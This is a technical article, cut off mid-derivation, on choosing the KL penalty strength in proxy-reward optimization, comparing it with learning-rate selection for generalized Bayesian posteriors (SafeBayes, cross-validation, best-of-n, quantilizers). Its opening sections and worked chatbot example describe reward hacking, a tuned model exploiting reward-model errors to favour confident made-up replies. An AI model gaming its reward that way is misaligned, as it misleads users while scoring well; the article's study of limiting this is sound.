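# Choosing regularization strength without ground truth in proxy-reward optimization

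## What does the strength parameter control?

In proxy-reward optimization, developers improve a system against a score they can compute because they cannot readily measure what they care about. In the usual example, a chatbot, developers collect human judgments about which of two replies is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the standard names for these two quantities. The *proxy reward* is the computable score, here the reward model's output. The *true reward* is the quality that people wanted from the replies, and often nobody observes it.

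Because the proxy has errors, developers seldom let the optimizer run as far as it can. They start with a *base policy*, written π0, which is a distribution over actions or outputs that they trust, such as the chatbot before any reward optimization. They then penalize the optimizer for moving away from it. This penalty is called regularization, and a single number, most often the KL coefficient β, sets its strength. If β is too large, the tuned chatbot hardly differs from the old one. If β is too small, the chatbot exploits the reward model's mistakes, and true performance can get worse as the proxy improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) ties this effect to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The natural way to choose β would be to try several values and keep the one with the highest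 true reward, but developers can't do this without access to the true reward.

Some statisticians choose a similar number when they suspect that a Bayesian model is wrong. They raise the model's likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, and have several data-driven methods for choosing η. Although the notation differs, β and η appear in the same optimization problem, so a method for choosing one is a candidate for choosing the other.

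### The price of leaving the base policy

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π0(a) ), with the sum running over actions a.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. If a policy always takes an action to which π0 gives probability one tenth, the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The divergence is infinite if the policy sometimes takes an action that π0 never takes.

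KL regularization subtracts this distance, at a price of β per nat, from the expected proxy reward r:

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

So β is measured in points of proxy reward per nat. It sets how much a given departure from π0 must raise the proxy reward to be worth making.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the penalty is for. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that pure reward maximization drives a language model towards producing only the single highest-scoring text, which would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the more common reason: the penalty keeps the policy near outputs like those the reward model was trained on, where its errors should be small. The two reasons need not lead to the same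 β. Only the first would justify a penalty if the reward were perfect. The problem of choosing β without the true reward comes from the second.

Whichever reason one prefers, the best policy has a closed form:

π_β(a) = π0(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(a) = β · ( log π_β(a) − log π0(a) + log Z ). Putting that into J, the two log π0 terms cancel and what remains is

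J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this argument with β explicit and treats it as a known result, the one that underlies variational inference, a family of methods for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

### The same problem in statistics

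Like Bayes' theorem, the formula for π_β multiplies a starting distribution by a factor for the evidence and divides by a constant. Korbak and colleagues interpret it this way, with π0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates this interpretation as an update to the pre-trained model, which is only modest when the penalty is strong.

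The statistical side of the match is clearest in Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They wanted to update beliefs about a parameter θ without claiming to know the process that generated the data. Their starting point is a loss l(θ, x), which is large when θ fits the observation x badly. With total loss L(θ) = Σ l(θ, xᵢ) over the data, they look for the distribution ν over parameters that minimizes

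η · E_ν[L(θ)] + KL(ν ‖ prior).

(They write w for η.) The first term rewards fit to the data and the second keeps ν near the prior. The solution is the *generalized posterior*:

ν(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp( −η · L(θ) ).

With log-loss, l = −log f(x; θ), and η = 1, this is ordinary Bayes. At η = 0, the distribution stays equal to the prior. As η grows very large, the distribution concentrates on the parameter that fits the data best, which for log-loss is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

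The policy problem is the same one, because maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing −J/β = E_π[−r(a)/β] + KL(π ‖ π0). Negative proxy reward takes the place of total loss, and 1/β takes the place of η. A small η therefore corresponds to a large β, and both mean strong regularization. Some authors, including Khalaf and colleagues, work directly with the *optimization strength* λ = 1/β, which, like η, is larger when regularization is weaker.

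The shared number sets how much a difference in score changes the odds between two options. Bissiri and colleagues point out that the update changes the log odds between two parameters by η times the difference in their losses. For two actions, the log odds change by the difference in proxy reward divided by β. At β = 2, a one-point lead in proxy reward multiplies an action's odds relative to the other by exp(1/2) ≈ 1.65. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

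β has no obvious default because it works like an exchange rate, so the right value depends on the scale of the reward. For log-loss, η = 1 is a natural starting point because it gives exactly the Bayesian answer when the model is correct. Bissiri and colleagues note that any other loss can be multiplied by an arbitrary factor, so its weight has to be chosen on other grounds. Proxy rewards usually have this problem too. If a developer doubles every score, β must also double to leave the policy unchanged, so a value that worked with one reward model is little help in choosing β for the next.

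A statistician might move η away from 1 because of *misspecification*, the case in which no member of the statistical model matches the process that produced the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a simple example. A fair coin decides each observation. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is pure noise around zero; on tails, both X and Y are exactly zero. Their regression models assume that the noise has the same variance at every X, which is false here. The models still include a good answer, the flat line Y = 0, which is the *pseudo-true parameter*, the member of the model closest in KL divergence to the data-generating process. In their experiments, ordinary Bayes moved to more and more complicated curves as data came in, instead of settling on this line, and predicted badly. A smaller η corrected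 much of this. They add that the best η depends on the true process, which the statistician does not know.

A developer choosing β is in much the same position, and the equivalence alone does not help. Korbak and colleagues concede in their limitations section that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on hyperparameters, of which β is one.

### Three replies, two values of β

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a customer's question. In A, the chatbot admits that it does not know. B is a short answer, and C is a long, confident one. The base policy picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

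At β = 2, the exponential factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.600, 0.495 and 0.272, which add up to Z ≈ 1.366. Dividing by Z gives the new policy. At β = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the same steps apply.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
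| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

Cutting β to a quarter turns C from an occasional reply into the usual one. This is good if C is a correct and thorough answer, but it makes the product much worse if C is confident because the chatbot made up its facts, and the arithmetic in the table is the same either way.

As β goes to zero, the chatbot gives reply C every time and the KL divergence approaches log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Lowering β can't raise the divergence beyond this, because C is the proxy's top-ranked reply.

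Kwa and colleagues observe that training procedures often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Other developers stop training once the policy has drifted a set distance, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping this way. In both cases, developers choose a distance in nats instead of β, and they must still do so without seeing the true reward.

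### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Two other methods limit optimization with a number that does not look like a price.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was worried about agents that maximize an incomplete goal, such as one that crashes the stock market while trying to make money on it. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from that fraction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule for a finite set of actions. Each action above the cutoff gets probability π0(a)/q, where π0 is the base policy, the action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the same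 as the base policy. As q approaches zero, it chooses only the action with the highest proxy reward.

The distance from the base policy is easy to find. Each action above the cut has become 1/q times as likely as before. If the cut falls cleanly between two actions, those are the only actions left, and

KL = log(1/q).

This is a special case of a result in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Sampling only from a subset of outcomes gives a KL divergence equal to minus the log of the subset's base probability. If the cut runs through an action, log(1/q) is only an upper bound. Carey shows that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the split action's probability rises by a smaller factor. In the example with three replies, the quantilizer with q = 0.4 keeps exactly B and C, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats. With q = 0.25, the cut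 runs through B, so the probabilities are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and the KL divergence is 0.97 nats, well under log 4 ≈ 1.39.

*Best-of-n* needs even less machinery. The system draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Here n sets the strength: n = 1 is the base policy, and larger n means harder optimization. The standard formula for its distance is

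KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each output with its percentile u under the base policy's distribution of proxy scores. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The largest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

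The no-ties condition matters because the formula is only an upper bound for discrete outputs, although researchers had been quoting it as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a counterexample in which the base model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n gets, the policy cannot move more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base model, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also shows that if no output has base probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below one, meaning that the n draws rarely contain the same output twice. Long texts usually meet this condition, but short answers, or outputs from a base model that has concentrated its probability on a few responses, may not.

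Where the formula holds, a small distance takes few samples, but larger distances take far more. Best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats and best-of-1,000 about 5.9. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would require an n of about 60,000.

Since the factor uⁿ⁻¹ in the density equals exp((n − 1) · log u), best-of-n is exactly the KL-regularized policy for a proxy that scores each output by the log of its percentile, with optimization strength λ = n − 1. This again assumes no ties. A quantilizer with a clean cut has the same form, but with a cruder score of zero for outputs in the top fraction and minus infinity for the rest.

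All three methods can therefore share an axis, measured in nats, but equal distance does not make them interchangeable. Here are three settings for the customer's question, chosen so that each moves 0.52 nats from the base policy:

| Setting | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β ≈ 0.755 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.11 |

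The KL penalty gets the most proxy reward for a given distance because it optimizes that trade-off. It also gives the confident reply C about twice as often as the quantilizer does. If the reward model has misjudged C, the KL penalty is the method most exposed to the error, even though it looks the most efficient on the proxy. Best-of-n and the quantilizer depend only on how the outputs are ranked, so stretching the top scores would change neither, whereas the KL-regularized policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

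For a language model, the exact KL-regularized policy has a constant Z that can't be computed, because it sums over every possible continuation of a text. Khalaf and colleagues study two substitutes for this policy. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·r). It behaves like the base policy when λ is near zero and like best-of-n when λ is very large. *Best-of-Poisson*, which they propose, runs best-of-n with n equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy scores are uniform, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exact policy's at the same mean proxy reward. Its strength parameter is the Poisson mean, which the user also has to choose.

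### What fills each role

| Role | Generalized posterior | KL-regularized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Things to choose among | Parameters θ | Actions a |
| Starting distribution | Prior | Base policy π0 |
| Evidence | Total loss on observed data | Proxy reward, with its sign reversed |
| Strength | η | 1/β |
| Strength zero | Prior | Base policy |
| Unlimited strength | Parameter with the lowest total loss | Action with the highest proxy reward |
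| Best available choice | Pseudo-true parameter | Action with the highest true reward |

The analogy begins to weaken in the last two rows. In statistics, more data brings the two rows together, because the average loss on the sample approaches the expected loss under the true process, and for log-loss the pseudo-true parameter minimizes that expected loss. The regression example shows that the posterior may take a very long detour on the way. No comparable process moves the action with the highest proxy reward towards the one with the highest true reward.

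One source of the trouble is that statistical evidence accumulates and a proxy score does not. Let N be the number of observations, as distinct from the n in best-of-n. Suppose two parameters differ in expected loss by 0.1 per observation, and η = 0.5. After N = 10 observations, the data have typically multiplied the odds of the better parameter by about exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. After N = 1,000, the factor is about exp(50), and a statistician who had picked η = 0.25 would reach it with twice the data. In well-behaved problems, then, a poor choice of η means that more data are needed, but its effect fades as they accumulate. A fixed reward model, however, gives reply C the same score every time, so at β = 2 C's lead over A always multiplies the policy's odds of C over A by exp(1) ≈ 2.7, and repeated scoring never corrects a bad choice of β.

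The statistician also sees outcomes from the true process, which are independent draws in Grünwald and van Ommen's setting. The model may be wrong about how those draws arise, but the statistician can hold some back and check whether a given η predicts them well. A developer who samples another thousand replies from the base policy and runs them through the reward model gets a thousand more proxy rewards. The developer learns more about how the proxy behaves but still has no observation of the true reward.

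## How do SafeBayes and predictive validation choose a posterior temperature?

Predictive validation tests each η on held-out outcomes and keeps the one that predicts best, which also sets the temperature, 1/η. This requires first choosing how to score predictions, and the choice matters because one natural score selects η near 1 in a problem where η = 1 predicts badly.

### Half the points at zero

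That problem is the coin-flip regression from Grünwald and van Ommen, in which about half the points are exactly at (0, 0) and the rest scatter around the line Y = 0. They fitted polynomials of every degree up to 50 to 100 points. Although their prior gave the flat line substantial probability, standard Bayes still produced a wavy curve, but it overfitted less than plain least squares. *SafeBayes*, their method for choosing η from the data, selected η ≈ 0.4, a temperature of about 2.5, and predicted well.

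The points at (0, 0) make standard Bayes do poorly, even though they lie exactly on the true curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained it on the other points alone, it did well. A likely reason is that each model allows only one noise variance for all X. The best single value is half the variance of the scattered points, because the other half of the data has no noise. Differences in log-likelihood between curves grow as this variance shrinks, so a curve that fits the noise in the scattered points gains about twice as much log-likelihood as it would in a correct model. Setting η to one half would cancel the factor of two. This explanation is rough, but it gives about the right size for η.

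The main experiments used 50 or 100 independent inputs, only four of which affected Y, and again placed half the points at zero. With 50 inputs, standard Bayes had about three times the squared-error risk of the best parameter until there were roughly 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 inputs. The extra inputs barely affected SafeBayes. It needed about twice as many points as it did when the model was correct, as expected if half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, standard Bayes did very well and SafeBayes was slightly worse.

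Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose difficult data on purpose. Standard Bayes suffered less when only a quarter of the points were at zero, or when those points had a little scatter of their own. A more careful prior didn't reliably fix the problem. With a prior recommended in the regression literature, standard Bayes worked when half the points were at zero, but when three quarters were, its risk was 20 times larger than before, while SafeBayes still worked.

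### SafeBayes step by step

SafeBayes goes through the data in order and scores each learning rate η by how well the posterior tempered with η predicts each point from the points before it.

1. Choose a grid of values for η. The main experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values from 1 to 1/256.
2. Take one η from the grid. For point i, compute the generalized posterior from the first i − 1 points only. For the first point, this is the prior.
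3. Compute the log-loss that each parameter θ would incur on point i, and average these losses over that posterior.
4. Do this for all N points and add up the results.
5. Repeat for every η on the grid and keep the η with the smallest sum. If several tie, keep the largest.

The statistician then computes the generalized posterior from all N points with the chosen η.

Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a toy model with two members, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8. Each has prior probability one half. Suppose the flips are heads, tails, heads. On the first flip, the 0.2 coin has a loss of −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 and the 0.8 coin has a loss of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, so the average loss is 0.92 at any η. After that flip, the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are 4 to 1 at η = 1, but only 2 to 1 at η = 0.5. The second flip is tails, so the average loss is 0.8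 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 0.22 ≈ 1.33 at η = 1 and about 1.15 at η = 0.5. The heads and tails cancel out, so the average loss on the third flip is again 0.92 at both values of η. SafeBayes would choose η = 0.5 because its total loss is 0.18 nats lower. Three flips are far too few to choose η reliably, but the calculation is the same with N = 100.

SafeBayes predicts each point from a posterior fitted only to earlier points, so it needs no held-out data. However, the chosen η depends on the order of the points, even when that order is arbitrary, which Grünwald and van Ommen call the method's one major disadvantage. Early predictions, which rest on almost no data, can also dominate the sum. Scoring only the second half of the points helped with some vague priors and otherwise made little difference.

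### Why the marginal likelihood returns η near 1

A Bayesian's first instinct would be to choose η as Bayesians choose many other settings, by maximizing the *marginal likelihood*. This is the probability that the model gives to the whole data set after averaging over its parameters. Statisticians call the approach *empirical Bayes*. It looks very different from SafeBayes, but for ordinary Bayes the chain rule of probability turns the negative log of the marginal likelihood into a sum of one-step-ahead prediction losses. The natural extension to other values of η is to minimize

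Σ −log E[ f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) ],

where E averages over the generalized posterior from the first i − 1 points. SafeBayes minimizes

Σ E[ −log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) ].

The two sums differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. In the regression experiment, the first sum gives η close to 1 and the second usually gives a value close to 0.4. Grünwald and van Ommen saw a similar failure in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients with a penalty that corresponds to 1/η. Empirical Bayes, a standard way to set that penalty, did very well when the model was correct but regularized far too little when half the points were at zero.

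The order matters because an average of models can make predictions that none of its members makes. In the toy model, give each coin a weight of one half. Their average assigns probability 0.5 to heads, so its log loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per flip. If the real coin is fair, each member alone has a long-run loss of 0.92 nats per flip. The average beats the best member by more than 0.2 nats per flip because it predicts like a fair coin, which the model does not contain.

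Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because log-loss is also the length of a compressed message, and the average compresses the data better than the best member can. If the model and prior were correct, the probability that the averaged prediction beats a parameter drawn from the prior by K nats or more would be at most exp(−K). In one run of the regression experiment, the lead after about 90 points had a probability below exp(−30) under that assumption.

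In the regression, the posterior at η = 1 contains many wavy curves with small noise variances. The curves nearly agree at X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average prediction is narrow at X = 0 and wider elsewhere. No single member of the model can do this, because each has the same noise variance everywhere. Averaging greatly reduces log-loss at the points where X = 0, and this can offset the loss from wrong curves at the other points.

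Some invented numbers show how the average can have lower log-loss but higher squared error. The best single member has a noise variance of 0.025. Suppose that the average has only a quarter of that variance at X = 0. Its log-loss at each (0, 0) point is then ½ log 4 ≈ 0.69 nats lower. Suppose also that at the other points the average has the same variance as the best member, but its mean is off by 0.14. This raises its squared error there by 0.02 and its log-loss by 0.02 / (2 × 0.025) = 0.4 nats per point. With half the points of each kind, the average's log-loss is about 0.15 nats per point lower overall, while its squared error is 40% higher (0.035 instead of 0.025).

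SafeBayes removes this reward by scoring each member on its own before averaging. Under the true process, no member has a lower expected log-loss than the pseudo-true parameter, so an average of the members' losses can't be lower either. A posterior therefore scores well only if it puts most of its weight on members that are individually good. In these regression models, a member with nearly optimal log-loss also has nearly optimal squared error, so a posterior that scores well also predicts well.

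The two sums differ little when the posterior is *concentrated*, meaning that nearly all its weight is on parameters that give the next outcome almost the same probability. The difference is 0.92 − 0.69, or about 0.22 nats, when each coin has half the weight, and zero when one coin has all of it. SafeBayes adds up these differences over the whole sequence, which matters because a posterior can be concentrated at one moment and spread out again later. If the real coin is fair, the count of heads minus tails strongly favours one of the two biased coins most of the time, but it keeps returning to zero, where the posterior again gives each coin half the weight.

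Grünwald and van Ommen split the SafeBayes score into a modified predictive loss and a gap of this kind. The predictive loss falls as η grows, because a larger η makes the posterior adapt faster to the data. In their experiment, the gap stayed small until about η = 0.5 and then rose sharply, so most runs ended just below that value. An earlier theorem by Grünwald supports the method when the ratio between any two members' probabilities for the same outcome is bounded. Under that condition, SafeBayes converges on the pseudo-true parameter if its posterior is averaged over all stages of the data. The ratio is unbounded in regression with normal noise, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments.

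The best η can depend on the task, even with the same data and model. For data compression, where only log-loss matters, Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes (η = 1) is the right choice. The smaller η is better for predicting Y with a small squared error and for knowing how large that error will be.

### Two versions of the SafeBayes score

The score described so far is the R version, for "randomized". It is the loss one would expect after drawing a parameter at random from the posterior and predicting with it. The I version, for "in-model", predicts with the single member whose parameters are the posterior means. On point i it costs

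−log f( yᵢ | xᵢ; E[θ] ).

The I version predicts with a single member of the model, so it can't benefit from averaging either. For linear models, its loss is never larger than the R version's.

When the statistician fixes the noise variance in advance, the I version minimizes only the sum of squared prediction errors, while the R version adds a term for the spread of the posterior, whose weight depends on the assumed variance. If that variance is much too large, the extra term dominates in small samples and pushes η upwards. In one ridge regression test, this made the R version perform worse than standard Bayes.

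Both versions of SafeBayes worked when the noise variance was learned from the data. In the ridge experiment, I-SafeBayes had the lower squared error but overestimated its errors, while R-SafeBayes estimated its own more accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen ruled out R-SafeBayes with a fixed variance but otherwise found neither version clearly better.

### Where ordinary cross-validation works and fails

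*Leave-one-out cross-validation* predicts each point in turn from a model fitted to all the others. Unlike SafeBayes, it does not depend on the order of the data. When Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose η by squared error, predictions were about as accurate as with SafeBayes, but estimates of the size of the prediction errors were slightly worse. This is not surprising, because the score is nearly the same as that of the I version of SafeBayes with a fixed variance.

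When they used the log-loss of the averaged prediction instead, cross-validation did terribly, even though the held-out points were just as fresh as before. Hypercompression really does improve this log-loss, on new points as well as old ones, so this score favors it. They suggest that cross-validation might work in general if it used the log-loss of the posterior-mean member, but they did not test this.

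Cross-validation also had trouble choosing how many inputs to include when η was fixed at 1. The leave-one-out version often kept too many. The ten-fold version, which removes a tenth of the data at a time, eventually found the right number. With fewer than 150 observations, both performed clearly worse than SafeBayes.

All this evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen concede that anyone who looked at their data would probably spot the problem. They know of one attempt on real data, a 2013 master's thesis by L. Jansen, in which standard Bayes did somewhat better on most data sets. Jansen used a hybrid of two SafeBayes versions that also did poorly on the simulated data, so the result is weak evidence about SafeBayes itself. It is still unclear how often real problems need an η well below 1.

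### When η stops mattering for prediction

Many statisticians would still choose η by cross-validating the *predictive density*, the probability density that the averaged prediction gives to each left-out point. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to this, arguing that once the sample is moderately large, nearly every η predicts equally well, so there is no meaningful best value.

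Their simplest simulation drew observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, fitted a normal model with unknown mean, and varied η from 0.01 to 100. They measured each prediction's *total variation distance* from the truth, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, the distance barely changed with η once η was above a small threshold, and the threshold fell as the sample grew.

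With a flat prior, the generalized posterior for the mean is normal, centred on the sample average, with variance 1/(Nη). The prediction for the next observation has the same centre and variance 1 + 1/(Nη), where the 1 is the variance of the observation noise and does not depend on η.

| η | Predictive variance, N = 4 | Predictive variance, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
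| 4 | 1.06 | 1.0025 |

The choice of η visibly affects the predictive variance with four observations, but with 100, a sixteenfold change in η alters that variance by less than 4%. The same change alters the standard deviation of the posterior for the mean by a factor of four. So η can strongly affect intervals for a parameter while barely affecting predictions of the next outcome.

The best η also varies from one data set to another because it corrects for the chance error in each sample, and more data do not reduce this variation. The prediction closest to the truth in KL divergence has variance 1 + ȳ², where ȳ is the sample average, so the best η is 1/(Nȳ²). Nȳ² is the square of the number of standard errors between ȳ and the true mean, and its distribution is the same at every sample size. The best η is 0.25 when ȳ is two standard errors off and 4 when it is half a standard error off.

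The possible gain is also very small. Suppose N = 100 and ȳ is two standard errors off. Moving from η = 1 to the best value, 0.25, improves the expected log-loss by about 0.0002 nats per prediction. The difference between the two log-losses on a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats, so it would take about 38,000 fresh outcomes for the improvement to reach twice its standard error.

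When McLatchie and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose η for the same normal model in small samples, most of the selected values were at the two extremes, η = 0 or η = ∞. At zero, the prediction uses only the prior, and at infinity it is the *plug-in* prediction, which treats the best-fitting parameter as certain. Cross-validation selected zero less often as the sample grew. Because it selects infinity with positive probability, the chosen η has infinite variance.

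Their theorem extends the point well beyond the normal model. Take any range of η that excludes zero and infinity. With high probability, the total variation distance between the prediction at η and the plug-in prediction is at most

2 · max{ ε + exp(−C · N · η · ε² / B), ν }.

Here ε is related to the radius of a ball around the best parameter, ν bounds the error of the best-fitting parameter, B measures how quickly the predictions change with the parameter, and C is a constant. As N grows, ε, ν and the exponential term all go to zero. The proof shows that the posterior has nearly all its weight inside the ball. All parameters in the ball give nearly the same prediction, so their average does too, regardless of how η distributes the weight among them. The plug-in prediction converges to the same prediction. A companion result uses KL divergence instead of total variation.

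The theorem does not require a correct model, and a simulation with a misspecified regression showed the same flat pattern. However, all the predictions approach the best member of the model, which may still describe the truth poorly. McLatchie and colleagues point out that if that member's forecasts are too confident or too vague, changing η will not fix them.

Plug-in prediction is not a safe default for small samples. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the first three flips are all tails, which happens about 6% of the time. The plug-in prediction is then that the coin will never land heads. This is the worst possible forecast, and any finite η would have done better. In simulations of such a coin model, η still affected the predictions for some data sets of 100 flips.

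The theorem also depends on the posterior concentrating around a single best parameter. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the paper's assumptions, and they do not know which hierarchical models do. They also exclude coarsened posteriors, which are designed to handle misspecification by not concentrating.

This condition explains why their result is consistent with the failure of standard Bayes in the regression. A hundred observations are plenty for estimating one mean, but not for estimating 50 coefficients when half the observations carry almost no information. At that point the regression posterior had not concentrated, and η made a large difference. With finitely many inputs, the posterior eventually concentrates, and the choice of η then hardly matters. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that standard Bayes may never recover if the number of inputs is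 unlimited, though their evidence is experimental. So η matters most for prediction before the posterior concentrates, and a statistician with a misspecified model may not know how long that will take.

### A posterior over η

If the data constrain the best η so weakly, reporting a single value is misleading. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, propose inferring a distribution over η instead. They split the data into a training set, which determines the generalized posterior at each η, and a calibration set of m further outcomes. They give η a prior and update it according to how well each generalized posterior predicts the calibration set.

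They need the second set because η can't be learned along with θ from the training data. If η were given a prior and exp(−η × total loss) were used as the likelihood of both, a positive loss would make this factor largest at η = 0, so the calculation would favour ignoring the data. Normalizing the factor into a probability distribution over data would make η an ordinary parameter of the model. With squared-error loss, for example, it sets the noise variance. Grünwald and van Ommen tried the equivalent of this with empirical Bayes, and it failed when the model was wrong.

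Lee and colleagues offer two ways to score the calibration set. The *product* score predicts each calibration outcome separately from the training data and multiplies the resulting densities, so it measures prediction. The *pooled* score is the joint density of all the calibration outcomes, so a single parameter value has to fit them all. With many outcomes, only values near the pseudo-true parameter fit them all, and the pooled score then measures how much density the generalized posterior puts near that parameter.

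Under the product score, each new calibration outcome is another test of η, and in regular cases the uncertainty about η shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Some uncertainty always remains under the pooled score, because even a very large calibration set only reveals where the pseudo-true parameter is. That location is a single piece of evidence about η, and many values of η may be compatible with it.

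Even the product score can select an extreme η. In one of the paper's examples, the model is normal with a fixed noise variance. If that variance is too large and the training average is close to the true mean, the best η for prediction can be infinite, because any remaining uncertainty about the mean would widen a prediction that is already too wide. The pooled score avoids an infinite η, which would put all the weight on the training average, because that average almost never equals the true mean exactly. But when the training average is far enough from the true mean, both scores can be best at η = 0, which discards the training data.

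Lee and colleagues argue that such a calibration can still be useful despite the result of McLatchie and colleagues, because their own analysis uses a different limit. The training set stays the same size while the calibration set grows, so even a small difference between two values of η eventually becomes detectable. They also have in mind models with many parameters, or with more parameters as data arrive, where the posterior may still be far from concentrated. However, the product score puts the logarithm outside the average, like the cross-validation that failed in the regression, so it should share that weakness when the goal is a small squared error.

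Most of their examples combine several data sets, one of which the statistician has reason to distrust. In these examples, η controls how much the suspect data can influence the shared parameters, from not at all at η = 0 to fully at η = 1. The method often selects η = 0. In their simulations, the resulting posteriors predicted test data better than ordinary Bayes did. In a large text problem, identifying the sense in which a word is used, the method chose optimal or near-optimal values of η.

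All these methods need outcomes from the true process that the posterior under test has not used. SafeBayes predicts each point before learning from it, cross-validation leaves points out, and Lee and colleagues set aside a calibration set. Draws from the fitted model cannot replace these outcomes, because they follow the model by construction and so carry no information about its errors.

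## How do information matching and coverage calibration choose a posterior temperature?

In a large sample, η has little effect on predictions of the next outcome, but it still sets the width of a parameter's *credible intervals*. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior's probability. Its *coverage* is the share of repeated data sets in which the interval contains the pseudo-true parameter. In a large sample, a 95% credible interval has about 95% coverage if the model is correct, but its coverage can be far lower if the model is misspecified. Information matching and coverage calibration try to correct this by choosing an η that gives the posterior the right spread. Unlike predictive validation, they set no data aside. They compare the variation in the observed outcomes with the variation the model predicts.

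### A model with the wrong variance

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the data have variance 4. The pseudo-true parameter is still the true mean, and the sample average x̄ still estimates it well, but the posterior has the wrong width. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is still 1/(Nη), as in the earlier normal example, while x̄ has variance 4/N over repeated samples.

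At η = 1, the posterior's standard deviation is half what it should be, and a 95% interval covers the true mean only 67% of the time. The two variances agree when 1/η = 4, so η = 0.25, a temperature of 4, restores coverage. The statistician does not know that the data's standard deviation is 2, so a method has to find this η from the data.

### Matching the information in one observation

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, imagine two experiments with one observation each. In one, the observation comes from the true process and the statistician updates the prior with learning rate η. In the other, it comes from the best-fitting member of the model and the statistician uses ordinary Bayes. They argue that the statistician should expect to learn the same amount from either experiment, and they choose η so that the expected amounts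 are equal. If the model is correct, the experiments are identical and η = 1.

They measure learning by *Fisher divergence*, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. For an observation x, the divergence between prior and posterior is

F(x) = ∫ prior(θ) · [ ∂/∂θ log posterior(θ | x) − ∂/∂θ log prior(θ) ]² dθ.

The log of the generalized posterior is the log prior plus η · log f(x; θ) plus a constant. The slope of the log prior therefore cancels, which leaves η times the slope of log f. Squaring it gives

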